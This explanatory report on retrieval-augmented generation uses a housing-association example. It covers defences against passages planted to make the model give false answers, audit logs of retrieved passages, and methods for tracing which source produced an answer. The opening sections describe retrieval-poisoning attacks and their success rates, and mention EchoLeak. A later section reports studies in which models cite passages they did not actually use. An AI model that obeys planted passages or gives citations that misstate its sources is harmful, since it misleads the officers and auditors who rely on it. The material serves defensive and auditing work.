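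On multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG becomes a simple majority vote. For example, an officer might ask how long the association has to fix a leaking roof. The correct answer is 7 days, and the search retrieves five passages: one from the repairs manual, one from a staff notice and three from emails and web pages.

If one of the emails gives a false deadline of 28 days and the other four passages give 7 days, the correct answer wins four votes to one. If all three outside passages say 28 days, the false answer wins three votes to two. The vote can also fail with fewer planted texts. If only the manual answers the question and three passages don't mention roofs, one false email is enough for a tie. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be protected only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the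 passages alone.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured what happens as the majority disappears. They adapted RobustRAG's keyword method to a system that retrieves five passages, then used another model to judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The figures below exclude cases where its verdict was uncertain.

| Question set | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
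|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23% false answers | 57% false answers |
| HotpotQA | 38% false answers | 71% false answers |

The results may be worse on HotpotQA because its questions often require facts from two documents. A question such as "Does Ms Ahmed's repair qualify for the seven-day deadline?" also requires two passages, one that describes the repair and another that gives the rule.

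Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and found that this warning can do harm. With one planted passage, it raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

Generating separate answers also takes more model calls. Each question needs five calls for the separate answers and one to combine them, so the association's 10,000 questions a day would need about 60,000 calls.

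TrustRAG did much better than the keyword method in both independent comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that RobustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 31%, while TrustRAG cut it to 5%. Planted texts filled nearly all five places in that test, yet the system with TrustRAG answered 68% of questions correctly. It probably relied on the model's training, which would not help with questions about a landlord's internal rules. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions that depend on retrieved documents. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of those documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%.

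### Giving some sources more weight

A simple vote gives a stranger's email the same weight as the repairs manual. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. Government documents get 0.90, established news 0.75 and user-generated content 0.40. A user's post with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.38, so it ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.54. The researchers chose the weights for health information and describe them as assumptions.

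Weights can also be used in a vote. If passage $i$ gives the answer $y_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the winner is the answer $a$ with the largest total

$$S(a) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=a} w_i.$$

The table applies this to the leaking roof, with a weight of 0.9 for the association's own documents and 0.4 for outside ones.

| Passages that answer the question | Simple vote (7 days to 28 days) | Weighted vote (7 days to 28 days) |
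|---|---|---|
| Two staff and two outside passages correct, one outside passage false | 4 to 1 | 2.6 to 0.4 |
| Two staff passages correct, three outside passages false | 2 to 3 | 1.8 to 1.2 |
| One staff passage correct, one outside passage false | 1 to 1 | 0.9 to 0.4 |
| One staff passage correct, three outside passages false | 1 to 3 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Weighting corrects the result in the second and third rows but not in the last. For policy questions, the association's rule of answering only from the manuals avoids the problem because it gives outside passages a weight of zero. The rule doesn't work for every question, since a tenant's email is better evidence than the manual about whether her roof is leaking. And if a false statement gets into the manual itself, the weights increase its influence, so approval at intake still matters.

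The software can also estimate the weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) starts with equal weights and takes a vote among the sources' answers to a set of test questions. It gives more weight to sources that agree with the winning answers, then repeats the vote until the weights settle. People don't have to guess the weights, but if most of the sources share an error, the method will give them more weight for it. A source could also be accurate on the test questions and contain deliberately false information on other topics.

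*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with the order of the search results. The model answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie. The first model then reads the chosen passages together, so it loses less detail than with RobustRAG's keywords.

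On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG was about as accurate as an undefended system (66.0% and 66.6%). When Shen and colleagues attacked by planting instructions in the top-ranked of ten passages, accuracy was 60% with ReliabilityRAG and 31% without it. They report similar trends for attacks that plant false facts.

### When nobody approves the source

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between coverage and trust. Limiting a service to a curated store keeps its sources trustworthy but leaves some questions unanswered, while searching the open web turns up material on almost anything, some of it poor.

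An assistant that searches the open web can still remove hidden text and save a dated copy of each page with its hash. But nobody has approved the page, no known owner will renew or withdraw it, and its author may change it an hour later. Access rights don't help either, because the page is public and the problem is whether its claims are true.

Search rankings are a partial substitute for approval. Shen and colleagues argue that attackers find it hard to reach the top results because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had earlier refused to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Each view is reasonable for some questions. An attacker who wants to mislead people about a well-known law has to outrank many established pages, but one who targets an obscure local scheme may find almost no genuine pages to outrank. *Data-Void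 Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies such gaps using web pages written for 56 invented claims.

Counting the pages that support a claim is risky because one person can repeat it on five websites, which a simple vote would count as five sources. Software can merge exact copies by their hashes, but rewording a page changes its hash. *GuardRAG* (2026), which removes suspicious groups of passages, warns that honest documents that closely agree can look like a coordinated attack.

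The association can restrict searches to a list of approved sites, such as those of government departments and the local council. It would lose some answers but would know who was responsible for each site. If officers need the wider web, the assistant should show those results separately from policy answers, with a note that nobody at the association has checked them.

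## Recording what was retrieved and shown to the model

A tenant may complain about wrong advice weeks after an officer passed it on, when the manual has changed and nobody remembers what the assistant wrote. To investigate, the housing association needs a retrieval record, a log entry that lists the passages the software found and showed to the model for one answer, and the version of each.

### Five sets of passages

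People who ask for the sources of an answer may mean any of five sets of passages. Suppose an officer asks how much notice a tenant must give before moving out.

| Set of passages | Number in this example | Can a log establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 20 | Yes |
| Kept after re-ranking | 8 | Yes |
| Placed in the prompt | 5 | Yes |
| Cited in the answer | 1 | Yes |
| Influenced the answer | Unknown | No |

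The numbers fall because the re-ranking step discards weak matches, and the software then drops duplicates and anything over its length limit. If only the search step is logged, the log will list 20 passages although the model received five. The log may also omit passages the model did receive, because in a longer conversation the software usually resends earlier messages along with their passages. The software should therefore list the passages in the finished prompt, just before sending it to the model.

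Citations are easy to log, but the model may cite a page that was never in the prompt or omit one that was, as Copilot did with the hostile email in EchoLeak. Comparing the citations with the prompt catches invented citations but not omissions.

A log can't show which passages influenced the answer. With five passages in the prompt, any of $2^5 = 32$ combinations could have influenced it, including none if the model answered from its training, and all 32 could leave the same log. Telling them apart requires changing the input, for example by removing a passage, and seeing whether the answer changes.

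Germany's data protection authorities make the same distinction in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), their joint guidance on RAG. They say documenting the sources makes the model's input traceable, but how the model produces its output remains opaque.

### A completed record

Here is an invented record for the officer's question, with the purpose of each field.

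| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request and conversation | Q-03127, in conversation C-8841 | Connects the steps of one answer with each other and with earlier messages |
| User | Officer 117 | Shows who received the answer |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42 | Shows which documents should have been current |
| Question | "And how much notice does he have to give?" | Shows what the officer wanted to know |
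| Query as rewritten | "notice period for tenant ending tenancy" | Shows whether the software searched for the right thing |
| Access decision | Housing officer role, manuals only | Shows why the search could return these passages |
| Model | Name requested, and exact version that answered | Reveals a change of model behind the same name |
| System prompt | Version 31 | Identifies the standing instructions in force |
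| Settings | Temperature (randomness) 0.2, no seed | Helps with a rerun |
| Tool calls | None | Shows what the assistant did besides answering |
| Safety checks | Label check passed; answer scored 0.02 against a threshold of 0.3 | Separates a check that passed from one that never ran |
| Answer | "He has to give four weeks' notice." | Preserves the exact words |
| Citations | Tenancy manual, section 6.2 | Shows where the answer sent the officer |

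The record also lists the six passages that the model read, out of the 20 that the search found. The version and the hash calculated at intake identify exactly what the model read, and the ranks and scores show why one passage was chosen over another.

| Passage | Version and start of hash | Search rank and score | Rank after re-ranking | In the prompt | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy manual 6.2, "Giving notice" | Edition 4, 9c1e | 1 (0.84) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
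| Tenancy manual 6.5, "Returning keys" | Edition 5, 47ab | 4 (0.71) | 2 | Yes | No |
| Tenancy manual 7.1, "Final rent account" | Edition 5, e03d | 3 (0.73) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Tenancy manual 2.4, "Joint tenancies" | Edition 5, 5f92 | 2 (0.75) | 4 | Yes | No |
| Repairs manual 9.1, "Final inspection" | Edition 12, b81c | 7 (0.66) | 5 | Yes | No |
| Tenancy manual 5.4, "Forms for leaving" | Edition 5, 20d7 | 5 (0.70) | 6 | No | No |

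If the software reuses a saved answer, no search takes place. The new record should then point to the record of the original answer.

### Tracing a wrong notice period

In this example, the officer told the tenant, Mr Novak, to give four weeks' notice, and he did. On 5 October he complained because the association had charged him for eight weeks. The association's required notice period had changed from four weeks to eight on 1 September, when edition 5 of the tenancy manual replaced edition 4.

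The investigator looks through the officer's records for 14 September and opens the one above. Its only citation is to edition 4, which was two weeks out of date. The hash matches the archived copy of section 6.2, which gives a notice period of four weeks, so the answer agrees with the text in the prompt.

The ranks show why the current rule never reached the model. Edition 5 moved the rule to section 5.4, but that section came sixth after re-ranking, and the prompt had room for only five passages. The old section was still in the store because the software updated the manual one section at a time, and edition 5 has no section 6.2 to replace it.

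The investigator then searches all records since 1 September for the old section's hash. The old section was in the prompt for 60 questions, and 38 of the answers gave four weeks. Those 38 answers went to 16 officers. For 11 of them, the tool calls include a draft email with a named recipient. For the other 27, the association has to ask the officers whom they told, since the log doesn't cover phone calls.

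The association should delete the old section and anything else left from edition 4, including saved answers. It should contact the affected tenants and decide whether to refund Mr Novak's extra rent. Finally, it should ask the question again and check that section 5.4 is in the prompt.

The record still doesn't prove that the old section caused the mistake, because the model may have answered from its training. If the model keeps answering "four weeks" after the section is deleted, the mistake needs a further fix.

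### What a log of titles would miss

If the association had logged only the documents' titles, the investigator couldn't have told whether the model had misread the new edition or correctly repeated the old one, because both are called "Tenancy manual". In the first case the association might need a different model or prompt, and in the second it would need to clean up the document store.

Finding the other people who received the wrong advice would also be much harder. There were about 240,000 questions over the 24 working days from 1 September to 2 October. If the tenancy manual was in the prompt for one question in ten, the investigator would have 24,000 records to check. At two minutes each, that would take 800 hours, compared with two hours for the 60 records that contain the hash.

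A log of only the cited passages and their versions would be better but incomplete. If 31 of the 38 wrong answers cited the old section, the association would miss the other seven.

### Why a rerun may not repeat the answer

An investigator without a record who asks the assistant the same question again may get a different answer, because the document store, the officer's access rights, the system prompt or the model may have changed since September. The model also chooses its words partly at random. Some services accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices, but reusing it only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard log fields.

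A correct rerun is therefore weak evidence that the original answer was correct. If the model gives the wrong notice period in 30% of runs, five reruns will all be right about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). The investigator can make the test fairer by sending the logged prompt directly to the same model version, which excludes any changes in the search, but the vendor may have withdrawn that version. The association has to store the original answer because it can't count on reproducing it.

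### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software makers common names for the data they send to monitoring tools. According to its *Inside the LLM Call*, the project's conventions for generative AI standardise how software records the model, the number of tokens and, if the team opts in, the full prompts, answers and tool results. Version 1.40 of the conventions made retrieval a separate kind of entry, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

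OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the rules for each field. The comparison below covers only the attributes made for generative AI.

| Field in the association's record | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes |
| User | None |
| Query text | Only if the team opts in |
| Passage identifiers and scores | Only if the team opts in |
| Passage versions and hashes | None |
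| Access decision | None |
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes |
| System prompt | Full text if the team opts in; a name but no version number |
| Settings | Yes |
| Tool calls | Tool name; inputs and results only if the team opts in |
| Safety checks | A general field for evaluation results |
| Answer | Only if the team opts in |
| Citations | None |

With the default settings, the association would know that a search and a model call took place, but not what the question, passages or answer were. The default makes sense because, as OpenTelemetry points out, such content is sensitive and often large, and recording it may conflict with regulations or with rules on who may see users' data.

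Even with every option switched on, the missing version field would have hampered the investigation into Mr Novak's complaint. If the identifier stays the same when an editor changes a passage, the log can't show which text the model read. The association could put the edition in the identifier or add a version field. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) recommends keeping the standard fields alongside any custom ones, so ordinary monitoring tools still work.

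The retrieval entry lists what the search returned, and there is no separate operation for re-ranking. To find out which passages reached the model, the association would also have to record the full prompt. OpenTelemetry warns that the prompt may exceed monitoring systems' size limits and allows software to shorten it, which could remove a passage without anyone noticing.

Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of their data, because that's enough to measure speed and errors. If the association kept one record in ten, it would have records of only about four of the 38 wrong answers. It should therefore exempt retrieval records from sampling.

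What gets recorded also depends on where the logging happens. Some firms route all model calls through a gateway, a program that can log every call. But a gateway doesn't record searches that run inside the application, as Wang acknowledges on the site of TrueFoundry, a company that sells one.

The conventions may still change. In June 2026 they moved to a separate repository, which was marked as under development and had no official release on 21 August, according to Wang. Some of the missing fields may be added later. In the meantime, the association should note in each record which version of the conventions that record follows, or a search across old and new records could miss some.

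### Full text or hashes

Storing the full text of every passage would cost this association little. At about 2,000 characters each, 50,000 passages a day take up 100 megabytes, or 25 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Storing only a 64-character hash of each passage would take less than one gigabyte a year. The stronger objection to storing full text is that it creates another copy of tenants' personal data.

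But nobody can recover a text from its hash. A hash is useful only while the association has a copy of the text to compare it with, so the choice depends on the type of content.

| Content | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals | Hash, plus an archive of every edition | The archive contains little or no personal data |
| Web pages | Full text | The site's owner may change or delete the page |
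| Tenants' emails and records | Identifier, version and hash; full text for a short time | Another full copy is a privacy risk |
| Questions and answers | Full text for a fixed period | No other copy exists |

Hashing doesn't make data anonymous. If a log contains the hash of a short text, such as an address, someone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. The association can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the text before hashing it. It should use the same string each time it hashes a given version of a passage, so that the investigator can find all the records containing that version.

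When data is sensitive or plentiful, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content outside the monitoring system and putting only a reference in the log. The content and the log can then have separate access rules. However, the guidance doesn't yet include a standard format for the reference, so a team that changes monitoring tools may have to convert its old records.

### How long to keep the records and who may read them

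Keeping logs longer helps with late complaints but exposes more personal data if the logs leak. The law firm Osborne Clarke recommends minimal logging as a privacy measure in *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), which conflicts with an investigator's need for as much detail as possible.

The association can reduce the conflict by deleting different fields at different times. It could check how long tenants took to complain in the past. If 95% complained within five months, it could delete questions, answers and copied emails after six months, and keep passage identifiers, hashes and officer numbers for two years. An investigator could still identify which officers received an answer based on the old section 6.2, though not what the answer said. An officer number is also personal data, so even this smaller record needs a deletion date.

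According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, people's rights to see, correct and delete their data cover prompts and outputs as well as the document store. So when a tenant asks for her data, the association has to search the copies in its log as well. If it needs Mr Novak's wrong answer as evidence, it should attach a correction to the record instead of overwriting the original.

The log needs stricter access rules than most of its sources, because no single officer is allowed to see all the passages it brings together. An engineer who opens a record to investigate a slow answer could come across the address of the tenant who fled a violent partner. Engineers usually need only times, identifiers and scores. The association could let only the data protection officer and one deputy open the texts, and log each time they do.

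Officers may also worry that managers will judge them by their questions. If officers avoid the assistant or ask vague questions, the records become less useful. Replacing names with numbers and storing the list of names separately helps, as does a written rule on when someone may look up a name.

### Protecting the log from tampering

Someone who made a mistake may have a reason to alter the record of it. To make changes visible, the software can include the previous record's hash when it calculates the next one:

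$$h_i = H(r_i,\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is record $i$ and $H$ is the hashing method. Changing one old record changes every later hash. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the association should send the latest hash each day to someone outside the team, such as its auditor.

If the records in a chain of this kind contained a tenant's email, deleting the email would break the chain. The records should therefore contain only the email's hash, with the text stored elsewhere. The association can then delete the text and its random string without breaking the chain.

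The chain doesn't show that a record is missing if the software never wrote it. To detect missing records, the association can compare the number of records with the number of answers that officers received.

### Legal duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes and monitor the system in use. This duty applies to the provider.

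Article 19 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. The provider must tell deployers how to collect and interpret the logs and must give authorities access to them, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. Deployers must also keep the logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), as the appliedAI Institute explains.

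None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include those used for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

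Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out what level of traceability suits the system's purpose. The article doesn't mention passage versions, but a log without them would be hard to defend for a system that answers from documents.

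An assistant that looks up notice periods probably isn't high-risk, although one that assesses tenants' credit could be. The housing association in the example is also British, so the Act would not cover an assistant it uses only in Britain. But British data protection law has similar rules on minimising data and on people's rights.

The German guidance (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2025) explains how existing European data protection law applies to RAG, for companies and public authorities that use it or plan to. It creates no new legal duties and does not expressly require anyone to log retrieved passages, but it does describe how documenting sources benefits transparency.

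The Datenschutzkonferenz requires staff who use a system for several purposes to have the right role for the purpose before they make a query. A retrieval record makes compliance easier to demonstrate because the access decision in it shows which role the staff member had.

The authorities also warn that the model may combine personal data from the documents with personal data from its training, which could breach the rule that organisations use data only for its stated purpose. This mixing may not be visible in the output, and a retrieval record wouldn't reveal it because the record contains only the model's inputs and outputs.

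### How many organisations keep such records

There seems to be no published survey of how many organisations keep records that identify passage versions. OpenTelemetry's defaults suggest that many don't, because they leave out the passages, and a team has to add the versions itself. This evidence is indirect, since a bank or a hospital may have built its own log without using these conventions. A buyer can check quickly by asking the vendor for the exact text shown to the model for a particular answer from last month.

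## Establishing which source an answer came from

A retrieval record shows which passages the model read, but the answer may not depend on any of them. Suppose an officer asks the housing assistant how often a gas boiler needs a safety check. The assistant replies "every 12 months" and cites section 8.3 of the repairs manual, which gives that interval. But annual gas checks are a well-known duty of British landlords, so the rule probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model may have relied on that instead of the manual.

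The difference matters once the association updates section 8.3 to require boiler checks every six months in its oldest blocks. A model that relies on memory will keep giving the interval as 12 months, and may still cite section 8.3.

### Support and provenance

A passage supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. The claim's provenance is its actual source, which may be a passage or the model's training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls attribution based on support "corroborative" and attribution based on causes "contributive". A cited passage can support a claim without being its source, and vice versa.

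| | The model used section 8.3 | The model did not use section 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 8.3 supports the answer | It reads "every 12 months" and repeats it | It recalls "every 12 months" and cites the section that agrees |
| Section 8.3 does not support the answer | It misreads the rule as "within 12 months of a complaint" | It invents "every two years" and cites the section because it mentions boilers |

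When a model misreads a passage, searching for text that supports its answer finds nothing, but a method that looks for what caused the answer can identify the misread sentence.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that a passage that agrees with a claim cannot confirm it unless the passage produced the claim. That seems too strong, because an officer who opens section 8.3 and finds "every 12 months" has good reason to believe the answer, wherever the model got it. The source of an answer matters more to the people who maintain the assistant, who need to know whether editing the manual will change the answers and whether deleting a document will stop a false one.

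### How citations get into an answer

The simplest method is to instruct the model to write a marker such as "[2]" after each claim. The model generates the marker like any other text, so the number may not match the passage it used. Software can reject a number that matches no passage, but it can't tell when the number refers to the wrong one.

Software can also add the citations after the model has written the answer. It splits the answer into claims and searches for the passage that best matches each one. This works with any model, but because the search comes afterwards, a match can show only that the passage supports the claim, not that the model used it.

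*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on the subject. Among the methods that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before the model writes and 18% look for it afterwards. Most of the papers have the model cite whole documents or paragraphs, and only 12% have it cite single sentences. A link to one sentence is much more useful to a busy officer than a link to a 60-page manual.

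Models find the right document more easily than the right sentence. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had models give a document's identifier and an exact quotation after each claim. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of correct sources that the answer cites. These are the scores out of 100 for one small model, Qwen3-8B, on ASQA, a set of factual questions with Wikipedia passages.

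| How the model produces the quotation | Right document | Right text within it |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a written instruction | 33.9 | 12.8 |
| Software lets the model write only words that are in the document | 74.6 | 55.1 |
| Software replaces an inexact quotation with the closest text in the document | 81.0 | 61.9 |

The improvement didn't extend to biomedical questions, where replacing inexact quotations lowered another model's score for the right text from 28.8 to 20.9. The ASQA questions also averaged only 1.6 documents each, so there were few wrong ones to choose. The biomedical questions averaged five, and 82% of the citations went to the first two. The housing association could check its own logs for the same pattern, because citations that nearly always go to the top-ranked passages may reflect the ranking more than the answer.

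### Entailment checks

An entailment classifier is a model that predicts whether a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Given section 8.3 and the claim "boilers need a check every two years", it should label the pair a contradiction.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built these checks into the writing of the answer:

1. The model answers from all five retrieved passages and adds citations. The classifier checks each statement against the passages it cites, and the software discards the statements that fail.
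2. The model looks at each passage separately, decides whether it is useful and, if so, answers from that passage alone. The classifier checks these statements too, and the software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
3. The model merges the surviving statements into one answer and keeps their citations.

Across four sets of questions and five open models, this method raised the citation F1 score by 6 to 12 points over ordinary prompting, for example from 44.4 to 56.4 with Llama 3 8B. Answers were about as accurate as with ordinary prompting. The classifier accounts for much of the gain. Without it, Llama's citation F1 score on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while accuracy barely changed. In a smaller comparison, the classifier did as well as DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general-purpose model.

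VeriCite makes up to 12 model calls per question instead of one. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring method. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard test suite measures citation recall with an entailment model called TRUE. VeriCite uses the same model as its filter. If Qian and colleagues scored their citations in the standard way, TRUE both selected the statements and scored their citations.

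VeriCite improves how well the cited sources support an answer, but it does not establish where the answer came from. Its second step narrows the possibilities by giving the model only one passage, so a statement must come from either that passage or the model's memory. The entailment check cannot distinguish between the two.

### Removal tests

If a passage produced the answer, removing it should make the answer less likely. To test this, the software puts the original question and answer back through the model and reads off the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The software then removes one passage and repeats the calculation. The leave-one-out score of passage $i$ is

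$$s_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all passages}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all but passage } i).$$

Suppose the association asks why the assistant told an officer that a tenant must give eight weeks' notice. The prompt contained section 5.4 of the tenancy manual, which gives the rule, and two others, one on returning keys and one on the final rent account. With all three sections in the prompt, the probability of "eight weeks" is 0.90. Without section 5.4 it falls to 0.05, and removing either of the other sections doesn't change it. Section 5.4 therefore scores $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$ and the others score zero.

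Suppose a staff notice that repeats the eight-week rule replaces the section on keys. The answer now has a probability of 0.92 with both copies of the rule in the prompt, 0.90 with either copy alone, and 0.05 with neither. Each copy scores only $\ln(0.92/0.90) = 0.02$, because when the software removes one copy, the other is still in the prompt. Removing both together would give a score of 2.91.

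ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes passages in random combinations:

1. It decides at random whether to keep or remove each passage, and calculates the probability $p$ of the original answer with the passages that remain.
2. It converts this to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
3. After a number of such trials, it fits the model

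$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the software kept passage $i$ and 0 if it removed it. The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. The fitting method, Lasso, pushes small weights to zero, since usually only a few sources matter.

Three passages have only eight combinations, so the weights are easy to work out. The table leaves out Lasso's adjustment. The two kinds of score use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

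| Passage | One copy of the rule: leave-one-out | One copy: linear weight | Two copies: leave-one-out | Two copies: linear weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy manual 5.4 | 2.89 | 5.14 | 0.02 | 2.69 |
| Section on keys, or the staff notice that replaces it | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.69 |
| Final rent account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random removals give both copies credit because half of the trials that remove the manual also remove the notice. But the linear model is only an approximation. It predicts a probability of 73% when one copy remains, but the true probability is 90%.

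ContextCite can also score single sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 random removals to find the two mainly responsible for an answer, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents approximations of leave-one-out that need less compute, one of which uses a smaller model to discard unlikely sources before the main model tests the rest.

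Neither kind of removal solves the boiler problem. If the model gives "every 12 months" a probability of 0.90 with section 8.3 and 0.85 without it, the section scores 0.06. The low score shows that the model could have produced the answer without the section, but not whether it used the section.

### Probability contrasts

A probability contrast removes all the passages at once and measures how much less certain the model becomes about the token that carries the disputed fact, such as "12" in "12 months". Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is highest when many tokens are equally likely. If the model considers eight notice periods equally likely without the manual, the entropy is three bits. If the manual leaves only one possibility, the entropy falls to zero, which suggests that the manual supplied the answer. For the boiler, the entropy would be close to zero even without the passages,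 which suggests that the model answered from memory.

This takes two passes through the model, compared with dozens for ContextCite. But all these methods need the probabilities of individual tokens, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't provide the ones required.

### Cited but Unused

Abbas and colleagues tested how often models cite passages they didn't use. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that then gave the false value had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory.

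For example, they changed the passages about the first iPhone to give 1967 as its release year, and the model answered "June 29, 1967". When they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

Six open models each received 800 questions from ASQA, with five passages per question. The second column below shows how many answers gave a clear result.

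| Model | Clear results | From memory | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but Llama did so about twice as often as a Qwen model of nearly the same size. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. A citation is therefore not evidence that the model used a source.

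The rates depend heavily on how false the new date was.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is sensible for a model to reject a passage that dates the iPhone to the 19th century, so the results for larger changes partly measure how well it rejects absurd evidence. The results for small changes come closest to showing where an ordinary answer came from, and Abbas and colleagues consider those figures the most conservative. About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers repeated the false value but also included the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. The researchers counted these as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's main rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

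Small flaws in the method can also distort the result. An earlier version changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a heading. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was also higher with four worked examples in the prompt (12.6%) than with none (5.4%).

Three annotators judged 120 of the results without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched the labels 83% of the time. Most disagreements involved answers where the model followed a false passage but objected to it.

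The test covers only answers containing a number that also appears in the passages. On two other sets of questions, with longer explanations or lists, few answers qualified, and only seven claims came from memory. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so results for today's much larger commercial models could be higher or lower.

### Can software detect these claims?

Changing the passages and asking again is too slow to do for every answer, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether faster methods could pick out the claims that came from memory. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

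| Method | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out, using the largest drop | 0.61 |
| Probability contrast over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70, depending on the version |
| Probability contrast at the disputed token | 0.79 |

They also ran ContextCite on one model, where it scored 0.51. Their explanation is that removing a passage measures how much it adds to the answer's probability, which can be small even when the answer came from that passage, if another passage or the model's memory could also have supplied it.

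Three other entailment classifiers did no better than chance either. The researchers argue that this is inherent in the check, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, so the passage does support the claim. This argument is sound for ordinary use but doesn't fit their experiment well. They had removed the true value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory. A good classifier should have given those claims low support scores, yet for one model their average score (0.33) was higher than that of the claims that came from the passages (0.21). The results may therefore reflect how badly these classifiers handle dates as much as the limits of checking support.

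The housing association's tenants come to harm when the model's memory and the manual disagree, as when the manual moves to six-monthly boiler checks. Simple software could compare the numbers in each claim with those in the cited passage and warn the officer about any that don't match. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this check would have caught all 35 claims from memory, because of the experiment's design, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the cited claims that came from the passages. The software would need to treat "eight weeks" and "56 days" as the same, and it would miss any claim from memory that agrees with the manual.

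The AUROC of 0.79 also overstates how well the probability contrast works, because the researchers told the software which token to examine. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the software had to check every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one.

A more serious problem is that the contrast shows whether the model can answer without the passages, which doesn't establish which source it used. That model could give the answer without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the changed passages for 191 of those 220. A warning based on what the model already knew would usually have been wrong.

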